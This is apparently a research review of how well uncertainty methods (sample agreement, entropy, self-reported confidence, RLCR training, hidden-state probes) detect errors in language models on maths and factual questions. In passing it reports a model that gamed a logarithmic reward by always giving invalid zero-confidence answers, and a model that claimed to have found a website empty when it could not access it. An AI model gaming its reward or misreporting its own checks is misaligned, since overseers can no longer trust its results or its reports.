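Newer models repeat more of their maths errors when they reason at length. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so the weights were the same in both conditions. Each model answered every problem eight times. For a problem with $n$ wrong answers, $n_a$ of which give the answer $a$, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match is

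$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If the wrong answers to the cookie problem are 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 5 and 5.75, three of the ten pairs match and $C$ is 0.3. The table shows the average $C$ over problems with at least two wrong answers. AMC, like AIME, is a mathematics competition.

| Dataset | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
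| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA, four options | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro, up to ten options | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Wrong answers match more often on multiple-choice questions, partly because there are fewer possible wrong answers. Two wrong answers picked at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. In open-ended maths, random wrong answers would almost never match, yet on MATH-500 about half the pairs of wrong answers do when the models reason. Many of these errors are therefore poorly described as arithmetic slips that give a different answer each time.

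The models make fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so the wrong answers in the two conditions come from different sets of problems. When Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each condition, the wrong answers still matched each other more often with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. Reasoning also cut the average share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14%.

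An error can still be detected when $C$ is high. If four of eight samples give 6 and four give 1.5, all the wrong answers match and $C$ is 1, but the samples still disagree and their entropy is 0.69. An error goes undetected only when the wrong answers match and few or no samples give the right one.

Zhang and colleagues examined cases in which the most common answer was wrong. They used existing data in which GPT-4.1 family models answered each question in several runs of 50 samples. On GPQA, the most common answer was wrong in 42% to 60% of runs in three of the four datasets. They used a question's other runs to estimate how often the model gave each wrong answer, then simulated independent samples with those frequencies. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement among samples in the wrong runs on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five open-weight models, it reproduced practically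 all of the agreement on both benchmarks.

A majority answer is therefore wrong mostly because the model consistently favors one wrong answer to that question, and more samples will give the same majority. On AIME, the answers the GPT-4.1 models favored may also have changed from run to run, perhaps because of unrecorded settings. Agreement among samples still predicted correctness overall, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.85.

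On hard science questions, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* found that neither agreement nor token entropy in a few samples could predict when a vote over 64 samples would be less accurate than a single answer. Predicting this is harder than predicting an error, because a model can be wrong even when voting doesn't reduce its accuracy.

Longer reasoning can also make errors vary more. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error on a question into bias, which stays the same across samples, and variance, which changes. For several reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, variance made up a larger share of the error on GPQA questions that led to longer reasoning. The same was true of the longer responses to any one question, so the difficulty of the questions can't fully explain the pattern.

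This result is compatible with Althoubi's because Hägele and colleagues compared shorter with longer reasoning, while Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning. Their variance also includes switching between a right and a wrong answer, which $C$ ignores. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions than smaller ones did, while their errors on the hardest questions varied as much or more, though the trend was noisy. When a model does fail, unanimous answers may therefore be most misleading on easy questions.

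### Token entropy on GSM8K and TruthfulQA

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports that token entropy separates correct from incorrect answers fairly well on GSM8K and barely at all on TruthfulQA. With Qwen3 14B on 500 GSM8K problems, the AUROC was 0.706 for a solution's mean token entropy and 0.724 for its maximum. The main AUROC reported for TruthfulQA was 0.52. Liu suggests that the model's reasoning shows some uncertainty when it miscalculates, whereas it states misconceptions confidently.

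On GSM8K, however, response length was a much better score than entropy, with an AUROC of 0.849. Combining the two gave 0.844, so entropy added nothing. Keeping the half of the answers with the lowest entropy raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%, but keeping the shortest half raised it to 96.0%. A long solution may mean that the problem is hard or that the model has made several failed attempts. Liu calculated entropy on a single solution to each problem, so the experiment doesn't test whether the maths errors would change from one sample to the next.

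The TruthfulQA AUROC also varies within the paper. Elsewhere it is 0.49 for Qwen3 14B in a comparison of models, and 0.60 when another language model grades the answers. With 0.60, the gap between the datasets shrinks from 0.20 to about 0.12.

Semantic entropy does poorly on TruthfulQA too. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that its AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.60 with four models, including 0.58 with Qwen2 7B. Detectors that were trained on answers labelled as right or wrong, and that used the models' hidden states as input, reached 0.80 to 0.94. The models seem to represent some difference between truths and misconceptions that their answers don't show.

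The comparison favours the detectors because Cho and colleagues supplied a right and a wrong answer to each question instead of letting the models write their own. A hidden-state detector reads the supplied answer, while semantic entropy in its usual form gives both answers the same score. The advantage of hidden states also disappeared on ordinary questions. With Qwen2 7B, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 on SciQ and two other datasets, about the same as a simple hidden-state method (0.91 to 0.97). On TruthfulQA, P(True) scored 0.48 and the hidden-state method 0.93.

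### How post-training makes samples more alike

A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and to write answers that people prefer. Liu argues that post-training also makes the model's samples more alike, and calls the resulting loss of information about uncertainty an "alignment tax". The measure is the share of questions for which all ten samples fall into a single group, shown in the table for 200 TruthfulQA questions.

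| Model | Base model | After training on example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 1.0% | Not tested | 28.5% |
| Mistral 7B (Zephyr versions) | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu 3 versions) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The Zephyr version used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Tulu 3 combined DPO with training on tasks whose answers a program can check. Post-training clearly made Qwen3's samples more alike, but Tulu 3's samples kept nearly all their diversity, so the effect depends on the training recipe.

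The share of questions for which all samples fall into one group also depends heavily on how the program groups the answers. Liu's main rule merges two answers if they share at least 40% of the pairs of adjacent letters they contain. On all 790 questions, this share was 40% with Liu's rule and 79% with a rule based on embeddings. On the 200-question subset, grouping with entailment models produced a single group for only 6% to 9% of questions, compared with 28.5% for the letter-pair rule. The share also fell with longer answers, from 32% with up to 40 tokens to 8% with up to 200, in a test on 50 questions. The direction of the effect is well supported, at least for Qwen3, but no single percentage describes its size.

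On questions where all the samples formed one group, semantic entropy necessarily had an AUROC of 0.5, while token entropy had 0.603. On the remaining questions, semantic entropy reached only 0.572 and token entropy 0.587. Semantic entropy does badly on TruthfulQA even where the samples still vary, so lost diversity can't be the main reason.

### When agreement matches accuracy

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, call a model semantically calibrated if, across a dataset, answers that 70% of its samples agree on are right 70% of the time, and likewise for every other level of agreement. They drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and graded the most common answer. They tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K, OpenMathInstruct (a set of harder maths problems), TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

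Base models were nearly always well calibrated on both facts and maths when they answered in a few words or a single sentence. Small models were calibrated about as well as large ones. A well-calibrated model can be wrong most of the time, but its wrong answers then tend to vary when it answers the same question repeatedly. A perfectly calibrated model would make no errors on questions where it always gives the same answer.

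The proposed explanation starts from the loss that training minimizes, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct text. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and that on questions like it the model gives its favourite a probability of 0.7 although the favourite is right only 60% of the time. The average loss is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673. Training should already have made any improvement this simple, if the model can easily learn it. To make this adjustment, the model must predict from the question alone how its probability will be divided among the possible answers. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement is available. Their experiments support the conjecture that training makes these improvements in practice.

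Written reasoning breaks this condition, because the model usually can't predict the result of a calculation before doing it. On the maths datasets, base models with written reasoning were underconfident. Suppose 60% of the solutions to every problem lead to the right number and the rest lead to various wrong numbers. The most common answer is then always right, but its confidence is only 60%. The results on GSM8K were close to this. Such underconfidence doesn't harm a user who wants the most common answer, and agreement can still rank answers well.

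Post-training often made models overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, training on example answers largely preserved calibration, while DPO damaged it. Liu found that all the sampled answers fell into a single group for only 4% of questions in a similar DPO model, so agreement can become misleading well before it is unanimous. Post-trained models with written reasoning were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct, which fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning models often repeat their errors on harder maths. However, Müller and colleagues found that agreement between final answers was well calibrated on long scientific and mathematical responses.

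Nakkiran and colleagues note that their theory doesn't apply to TruthfulQA, because the theory covers only questions whose answers follow the same patterns as the training data. Poor calibration on TruthfulQA would not contradict the theory. Training rewards a model for matching its training text, so when that text repeats a misconception, the model can match it well and still be confidently wrong.

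### Consistency and correctness

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that most uncertainty methods for language models are a form of unsupervised clustering. Clustering programs sort data into groups without correct labels, and can measure how compact the groups are but not whether they are meaningful. Semantic entropy groups answers explicitly, and the eigenvalue score of Lin and colleagues estimates the number of groups. Both measure whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they are correct.

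Chen and colleagues extend the argument to P(True), but less convincingly. Their evidence is a plot in which hidden states with high and low P(True) form separate clusters. The model calculates P(True) from its hidden states, so we should expect some separation whatever the score measures. Their claim excludes token entropy, ensembles of separately trained models, and detectors trained on graded answers.

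They also show that the methods disagree about which questions are uncertain. For a set of science questions, they listed the 10% that each method rated most uncertain. For each pair of methods, they then divided the number of questions on both lists by the number on at least one. The result was between 0.08 and 0.22, while two random lists would give about 0.05. Two lists this different can't both be good guides to errors, but the comparison doesn't show which one is, if either.

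Consistency predicts correctness well in practice, but Chen and colleagues argue that a high AUROC mostly reflects easy cases and can hide confident errors. Suppose a model gives 900 right answers, all unanimous, and 100 wrong ones, of which 90 vary and 10 are unanimous. The 90 varying errors rank as more uncertain than every right answer, and the other 10 tie with the right answers, so the AUROC is 0.95. Yet consistency catches none of the 10 unanimous errors. Chen and colleagues propose measuring the share of errors a method catches while raising almost no false alarms, but that share would still be 90% here. The error rate among unanimous answers would be more revealing. It is 10 out of 910, or 1.1%, in this example, and was between 14% and 44% in Ma and colleagues' experiments.

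Consistent answers are not always correct, but consistency and correctness nearly coincide on tasks where wrong answers can vary widely and the model has no strong preference for one of them. Chen and colleagues say that any uncertainty method should first pass tests in maths and programming, where a program can check the answer. Agreement among a model's answers passed such a test on GSM8K in experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Xia and colleagues. Agreement is also reliable for base models that answer TriviaQA questions briefly, where it matches their accuracy. These results don't justify trusting agreement on TruthfulQA, because its questions target misconceptions that a model is likely to repeat.

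## The model's own confidence reports and trained detectors

Agreement between samples can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. An experimenter can instead ask the model whether its answer is right, or train a detector on graded answers. Both methods use information other than how much the answers vary, so they could in principle catch such mistakes.

### Ways to ask for a confidence

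The simplest prompt asks the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, but the ratings tend to be near the top of the scale. Llama 3.2, for example, reported an average of 98.8% on GSM8K. Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model and Enhancing Their Trustworthiness*, also found that most ratings were above 90. Their method, BSDetector, therefore asks the model to judge a proposed answer as "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". The first prompt shows the question and the answer and asks for a short analysis before the verdict. A second prompt asks whether the model is really sure and has it choose again. The self-check score is the average of the two verdicts, with "correct" counted as 1, "incorrect" as 0 and "not sure" as 0.5. The score can take only five values, so many answers tie.

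P(True) avoids these ties because the probability of the verdict "True" can be any number from 0 to 1. Some versions also show the model several of its own sampled answers so that it can check whether they agree. In P(True), the model usually gives its verdict immediately, while in BSDetector it writes an analysis first.

### Checking a calculation and checking a fact

Written analysis should help more with maths than with facts. In the problem about Beth's cookies, a model can check its answer by multiplying 6 cookies by 16 people to get 96, and comparing this with four batches of 24. This check doesn't depend on the steps of the original solution. A model that has named *The Guns of Navarone* can try to recall when the film came out and where it is set, but these details come from the same memory as the title. If the model has learned a misconception, related facts from the same texts may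 well support it.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) includes examples of both kinds of check, written by models that the researchers trained to report their confidence. When asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, the model gave a wrong name and reported 25% confidence in it, partly because the name was not well known in the field. This was a reasonable test of plausibility, but it couldn't supply the right name. The model also wrote that the awarding society's website had no information on the winner, although it had no way to look at the website.

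The maths example shows that a model may not use the checks available to it. Five friends watched 15, 19, 25, 21 and 11 films, or 91 in total, and the problem asks how many different films they saw. All five saw 5 of the films, three of them shared another 3, and the remaining two shared another 2. The model subtracted 20 for the films that everyone saw and stopped at 71. It should also have subtracted 6 and 2 for the smaller groups, which gives 63. In its analysis, the model discussed whether the wording was ambiguous and gave a confidence of 60% without redoing the count.

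### Early results from BSDetector

Chen and Mueller tested two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and its successor GPT-3.5 Turbo. The full BSDetector score gives a weight of 0.3 to the self-check and 0.7 to the answer's agreement with five further samples that include written reasoning. The last two columns of the table show AUROCs.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | Self-check | Self-check and agreement |
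|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | GSM8K | 12.5% | 0.521 | 0.867 |
| text-davinci-003 | SVAMP | 65.7% | 0.619 | 0.936 |
| text-davinci-003 | TriviaQA | 69.8% | 0.653 | 0.828 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 47.5% | 0.831 | 0.951 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | SVAMP | 75.3% | 0.839 | 0.927 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | TriviaQA | 73.5% | 0.655 | 0.817 |

The newer model's self-check was far better than the older model's on maths but almost the same on trivia. This fits the idea that recomputing an answer helps only if the model can do the calculation. The older model solved one in eight GSM8K problems, so its second attempt was probably little better than its first.

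The experiment also gave the check an advantage on maths, because the prompt for the check asked for step-by-step analysis and the prompt for the graded answers did not. GPT-3.5 could therefore catch mistakes that it had made only because it answered without working through the problem. The agreement part of BSDetector had the same advantage. When Chen and Mueller removed the reasoning from the extra samples, the full score fell from 0.951 to 0.837 on GSM8K but only from 0.817 to 0.792 on TriviaQA. Using BSDetector to choose the best of five answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 22 percentage points on GSM8K and by 2.5 on TriviaQA. A model that already reasons before answering has less to gain from having its answers checked this way.

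### P(True) on more recent models

P(True) does not show the same advantage on maths. Yaldiz and colleagues tested the version that includes sampled answers, and its AUROC was lower on GSM8K than on TriviaQA for all five models. With Llama 3 8B, it fell only slightly, to a still useful 0.797. With Mistral 7B, it fell from 0.805 to 0.665. The other three models scored between 0.486 and 0.540 on GSM8K, close to chance, though two of them had scored only slightly above 0.6 on TriviaQA.

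Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, report that P(True) with Qwen2.5 14B has an AUROC of 0.652 on both TriviaQA and GSM8K, and 0.604 on SciQ. The model gives its verdict without first writing out any working, which could explain why P(True) does no better on GSM8K than on TriviaQA. Testing this would require comparing verdicts with and without a written analysis on the same answers.

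### Hedging words

A model can also express confidence in words such as "probably". Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected 115 such expressions from psychology research, with an average of 336 human ratings for each. They gave models a list of expressions to use in their step-by-step answers, then averaged the human ratings of the expressions in each answer.

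With GPT-4o on SciQ, this simple score beat semantic entropy by more than five AUROC points. On GSM8K it had an AUROC of 0.41, worse than chance, so the answers that sounded more confident to people were wrong more often. Duan and colleagues then used graded answers to learn how much confidence each expression indicates when a model uses it. For GPT-4o on SciQ, the learned values differed widely from the human ratings.

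| Expression | Human rating | Learned value for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

According to these values, an answer from GPT-4o that contains "I think" is more likely to be correct than one that contains "very likely". The learned value of zero for "likely" is implausible as a general rule and may be based on very few answers, since the training data included only 300 questions from each dataset.

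With learned values, GPT-4o's AUROC on GSM8K rose to about 0.6. It was 0.700 on SciQ and 0.573 on TriviaQA, so the two factual datasets differed from each other more than either did from maths. The pattern was similar for Qwen2.5 72B, which scored 0.717 on SciQ, 0.645 on TriviaQA and 0.679 on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. These are the most recent results on hedging, but the models date from 2025 or earlier. They show that a model's hedging should not be taken at face value, especially on maths. Tao and colleagues found hedging more informative in reasoning subjects, but these results do not establish that it is generally more informative for one kind of task.

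### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that it also depends on the model's stated confidence $q$, between 0 and 1. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

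$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 1, it earns 1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong, an average of 0.20. If it states 0.6, it earns 0.84 or −0.36, an average of 0.36, which is the highest possible for this answer. When an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $p$, it earns $p^2$ on average, so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

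When Damani and colleagues replaced the squared penalty with a logarithmic one in a small guessing game, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, which made it perfectly calibrated but left it with zero accuracy. With the squared penalty, it made real guesses and was right 34% of the time. The problem did not appear when they tried the logarithmic penalty on ordinary questions.

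For the main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5 7B to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score. They trained one version on 15,000 maths problems and another on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages. In two thirds of the HotpotQA examples, they removed one or both of the required passages. The table shows the AUROC of the stated confidence.

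| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | MATH-500 | GSM8K | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Trained on maths, ordinary reward | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Trained on maths, RLCR | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Trained on maths, RLCR after warm-up | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Trained on HotpotQA, RLCR | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

RLCR training on maths improved the ranking on TriviaQA as much as on maths problems, and lowered the expected calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.37 to 0.10. On SimpleQA, the AUROC of 0.52 was barely above chance, and the calibration error was still 0.54. The model answered only 12% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 61% on TriviaQA. The improvement in confidence estimates therefore carried over from maths to common facts but hardly at all to obscure ones.

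The "warm-up" version first learned from 500 analyses of uncertainty written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Its confidence estimates were the best of the maths-trained versions on all four datasets, but part of its success on factual questions may come from making errors that are easy to spot. On questions unrelated to maths, it sometimes worked out the right answer and then replaced it with an arbitrary number. When Damani and colleagues added a warning against this to the prompt, average accuracy on five datasets outside maths rose from 43.8% to 49.8%, while the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62.

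Training on HotpotQA produced better confidence on maths than plain RLCR training on maths did. On GSM8K the scores were 0.74 and 0.63, a difference larger than the reported sampling error. The maths-trained version solved more of the problems, so the two versions did not make the same mistakes. The missing passages in HotpotQA may also have helped by giving the model many clear examples of questions it could not answer reliably.

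Asking for a written analysis without changing the reward improved calibration much less than RLCR did. For a model trained on HotpotQA with the ordinary reward, adding the analysis at test time lowered the average calibration error on six other datasets from 0.46 to 0.39. With RLCR, the error was 0.26 without the analysis and 0.21 with it.

### How trained detectors work

A trained detector leaves the answering model unchanged. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, describe how to build one from graded answers. A program feeds each question and answer into a language model and records the model's hidden states and the entropy at each token. The experimenter then fits a second, usually much smaller, model to predict the grade from these numbers. Its prediction serves as the confidence score for a new question, without an answer key.

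A detector can use hidden states from a different language model than the one that wrote the answer. If a commercial service returns only text, an open model can process the question and answer to supply the hidden states. The detector then depends on what the open model represents about the answer, which may differ from what the original model represents.

The simplest detector on hidden states is a linear probe. If $h$ is the list of numbers in a hidden state, the probe calculates

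$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Geometrically, the probe looks for one direction in the space of hidden states along which right and wrong answers separate. A probe trained on trivia will work on maths only if the same direction separates right and wrong answers there too.

### LARS and its transfer to maths

Yaldiz and colleagues trained LARS, a scorer that uses token probabilities instead of hidden states. They divided the probability range into bands and gave each band its own code. A small text model with 125 million parameters takes as input the question and then the answer, with each answer token followed by the code for its probability. The model can therefore learn that a moderate probability is normal for one kind of word but suggests an error for another.

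LARS combines text with token probabilities, which matters because probabilities differ by type of answer. On TriviaQA, Llama 2 7B gave dates higher probabilities than names of people, although it was about equally accurate on both. A plain average of token probabilities would therefore rate the dates too highly. LARS did better with both inputs. With Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, it had an AUROC of 0.851, compared with 0.750 when Yaldiz and colleagues trained it on the text alone and 0.721 for a simple network trained on the probabilities alone.

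To test transfer, they trained one version on GSM8K and another on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and tested both on GSM8K. The table also shows two scores that don't require graded answers: the average token probability and TokenSAR, which gives more weight to tokens that matter more to the meaning.

| Answering model | Average token probability | TokenSAR | LARS trained on facts | LARS trained on GSM8K |
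|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.686 | 0.719 | 0.684 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.570 | 0.579 | 0.603 | 0.720 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.615 | 0.636 | 0.635 | 0.738 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.567 | 0.619 | 0.630 | 0.708 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.556 | 0.579 | 0.576 | 0.706 |

Training the scorer on maths gave an AUROC 0.09 to 0.14 higher than TokenSAR's. Training it on facts brought almost no benefit, and with Llama 3 8B the scorer did worse than TokenSAR. Yaldiz and colleagues suggest that a scorer tuned to names of people and organizations is poorly suited to numbers.

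Transfer between factual datasets worked much better. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, LARS scored 0.872 when trained on TriviaQA and 0.824 when trained on Natural Questions, still above 0.799, the best comparable score from an untrained method. Changing the answering model also lowered the score only a little, so the kind of question mattered more than which model answered it. In another test, LARS scored 0.874 on Llama 3's answers after training on that model's answers, and 0.836 after training on Llama 2 7B's.

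### From maths to facts

Damani and colleagues ran a test in the opposite direction. They trained several detectors on answers from models that had learned with the ordinary reward, including a linear probe on the final layer and a full classifier. The classifier was a second 7-billion-parameter model that read the question and the solution and predicted whether the answer was right. The AUROCs were as follows.

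| Detector | Trained on | MATH-500 | GSM8K | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full classifier | Maths | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Linear probe | Maths | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Full classifier | HotpotQA | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Linear probe | HotpotQA | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maths-trained classifier ranked maths answers better than plain RLCR did, but RLCR was better on TriviaQA (0.67 against 0.57). So a self-report can do worse than a classifier on the task it was trained for and still transfer better to another task. Damani and colleagues suggest that training one model to both answer and judge its answers lets the two tasks use the same internal representations. RLCR also kept adjusting the model's confidence as its accuracy improved, while the classifiers were trained on answers from a finished model.

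In the HotpotQA rows, both detectors did worse on the other factual datasets than on MATH-500, so the results do not divide simply into facts and maths. HotpotQA supplies passages to read, whereas TriviaQA and SimpleQA test memory, so the detectors faced a new kind of task even on factual questions. MATH-500 also mixes easy and very hard problems, and a detector may be able to recognize the hard ones from their text.

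The usefulness of token probabilities also depended on training. The average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.78 on GSM8K after training on HotpotQA with the ordinary reward, but 0.48 after training on maths with the same reward. The maths-trained model probably settles more firmly on an answer during its reasoning, so the probability of the final answer no longer reflects its uncertainty. Anyone who retrains a model should therefore retest its uncertainty scores, even those that require no training.

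A model's hidden states contain information about correctness that its written answer lacks. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the representations of individual tokens carry signals of truthfulness that help detect errors and sort them by type. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained linear probes on hidden states recorded after the model had read a trivia question but before it began to answer. In three families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes also predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. This is evidence that different kinds of factual question share a direction in the hidden states, though generalizing between them is a smaller step than generalizing from trivia to maths.

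### Scoring the question before the answer

A probe on the question can predict an error before the system spends time on an answer. Chen, de Melo and colleagues do this without graded answers. Their prompt asks the model whether it can answer the question accurately, yes or no, and a program compares the probabilities of the two words. The program makes the same comparison at every layer $l$ and for the last several tokens $n$ of the prompt, and averages the results:

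$$\text{Internal Confidence} = \sum_{n}\sum_{l} w_n^{(l)}\, P(\text{Yes} \mid h_n^{(l)})$$

The weights $w$ are largest for the last token at the last layer and fall with distance from it. The table shows the AUROC of this score, and of several simpler ones for the largest model.

| Model | Score | TriviaQA | SciQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | Internal Confidence | 0.647 | 0.607 | 0.539 |
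| Llama 3.1 8B | Internal Confidence | 0.687 | 0.581 | 0.657 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Internal Confidence | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.668 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | "Yes" at the last token and layer only | 0.678 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Improbability of the question, summed over tokens | 0.593 | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Perplexity of the question | 0.591 | 0.601 | 0.540 |

Internal Confidence worked best on TriviaQA with all three models, and with the two larger ones it worked better on GSM8K than on SciQ. On GSM8K, however, simply adding up the improbability of the question's tokens did about as well. This sum had an AUROC of 0.664 with Qwen and did better than Internal Confidence with the two smaller models. The sum grows with the length of the question, while perplexity, which averages out the length, reached only 0.540. Longer word problems are probably harder, so part of what Internal Confidence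 detects on GSM8K may be length. On TriviaQA, Internal Confidence was far ahead of both scores, so the model's assessment of its own knowledge seems to add information that those scores miss.

Scores that use the answer were more accurate but much slower. With Qwen, the best of them reached 0.781 on TriviaQA, 0.715 on SciQ and 0.685 on GSM8K. Internal Confidence took 0.3 seconds per GSM8K problem, and the fastest of the others took about 10 seconds. Because Internal Confidence is computed before the model answers, it can help decide whether to search for information or pass the question to a larger model, but it can't detect mistakes in the model's calculation.

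The layers that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions also differed by task. They were usually near the end of the model for TriviaQA and SciQ, lower down for GSM8K, and in the middle for TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, the probability of "yes" at Phi-3's last layer, meaning that it could answer the question, had an AUROC of 0.396, so it tended to be higher for questions the model got wrong. A detector that reads a single layer chosen on trivia could therefore miss much of the same model's information about a maths problem.

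## How grading and test design change the comparison

An AUROC is only as reliable as the grades used to compute it, and experimenters usually grade factual and mathematical answers differently. Chen and colleagues, who estimated uncertainty before the model answered, graded TriviaQA and SciQ answers by word overlap with the answer key. For GSM8K, they had another language model, Mistral Large, check both the reasoning and the final answer. This difference in grading may account for part of the gap they found between trivia and maths.

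### How graders make mistakes

| Grader | Answer in the key | Model's answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of aliases, accepted anywhere in the text | The Guns of Navarone | "Either The Guns of Navarone or The Longest Day" | Right |
| Word overlap above 0.3 | alpha decay | "beta decay" | Right |
| Judging model | KRAS G12C | "KRAS G12D" | Right, if the judge overlooks the last letter |
| Matching number | 6 | "24 ÷ 4 = 6 cookies each" | Right |

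All four grades are too generous, but the same graders can also mark correct answers wrong, for example when an alias list is missing a valid name.

Chen and colleagues measured word overlap with ROUGE-L, which counts the words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. If an answer of $n$ words shares $m$ words with a key of $k$ words, the usual version of the score is

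$$F = \frac{2m}{n + k}$$

When the key is "alpha decay", the answer "Beta decay" shares one word with it, so it scores 2/4, or 0.5, and passes. The answer "The least dangerous of the common kinds of radioactive decay is alpha decay" contains the whole key but has 13 words, so it scores 4/15, or 0.27, and fails.

Matching numbers avoids these problems but ignores the reasoning. In the question about Beth's cookies, a model that overlooks the 16 people and divides two dozen by four batches also gets 6. Chen and colleagues graded the reasoning to catch answers that are right by chance. A correct final number on GSM8K can therefore be marked wrong, while a lucky guess at a film title on TriviaQA still counts as right.

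Grading the reasoning also puts agreement methods at a disadvantage. If a model makes the same mistake about the batches every time, all its samples agree on 6, and the judge marks them all wrong. In the GSM8K test with Qwen2.5 14B, the AUROC was 0.600 for semantic entropy, 0.567 for Lin and colleagues' eigenvalue score, and 0.685 for sequence probability. The grading may have contributed to the lower scores of the agreement methods, but the difficulty of comparing worked solutions could also explain them.

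### Random grading errors

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, calculate how grading errors affect the AUROC. Let $r$ be the share of answers graded right that really are right, and $w$ the share of answers graded wrong that really are wrong. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score, their formula simplifies to

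$$\text{measured AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (r + w - 1)\left(\text{true AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

These errors pull every method towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the order of the methods on one dataset should stay the same, apart from chance, as long as $r + w$ is greater than 1.

A comparison between tasks lacks this protection because the graders can have different error rates. Suppose a method has a true AUROC of 0.85 on both trivia and maths. If number matching has $r = w = 0.99$, the measured AUROC on maths is 0.84. If word overlap has $r = 0.90$ and $w = 0.80$, the measured AUROC on trivia is about 0.75. The method would seem to work much better on maths, but only because of the grading.

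### Shared biases

Grading errors can also change how the methods rank if the grader and the uncertainty score respond to the same irrelevant feature. Length is the clearest example. ROUGE-L gives long answers low marks, and sequence probability gives them high uncertainty. When ROUGE-L wrongly rejects a long correct answer, sequence probability gets credit for detecting an error that the model didn't make.

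In the example below, the grader rejects the right answer R because it is long.

| Answer | Length | Truth | Grade | Score that rises with length | Score unrelated to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Short | Right | Right | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Q | Short | Right | Right | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| R | Long | Right | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.1 |
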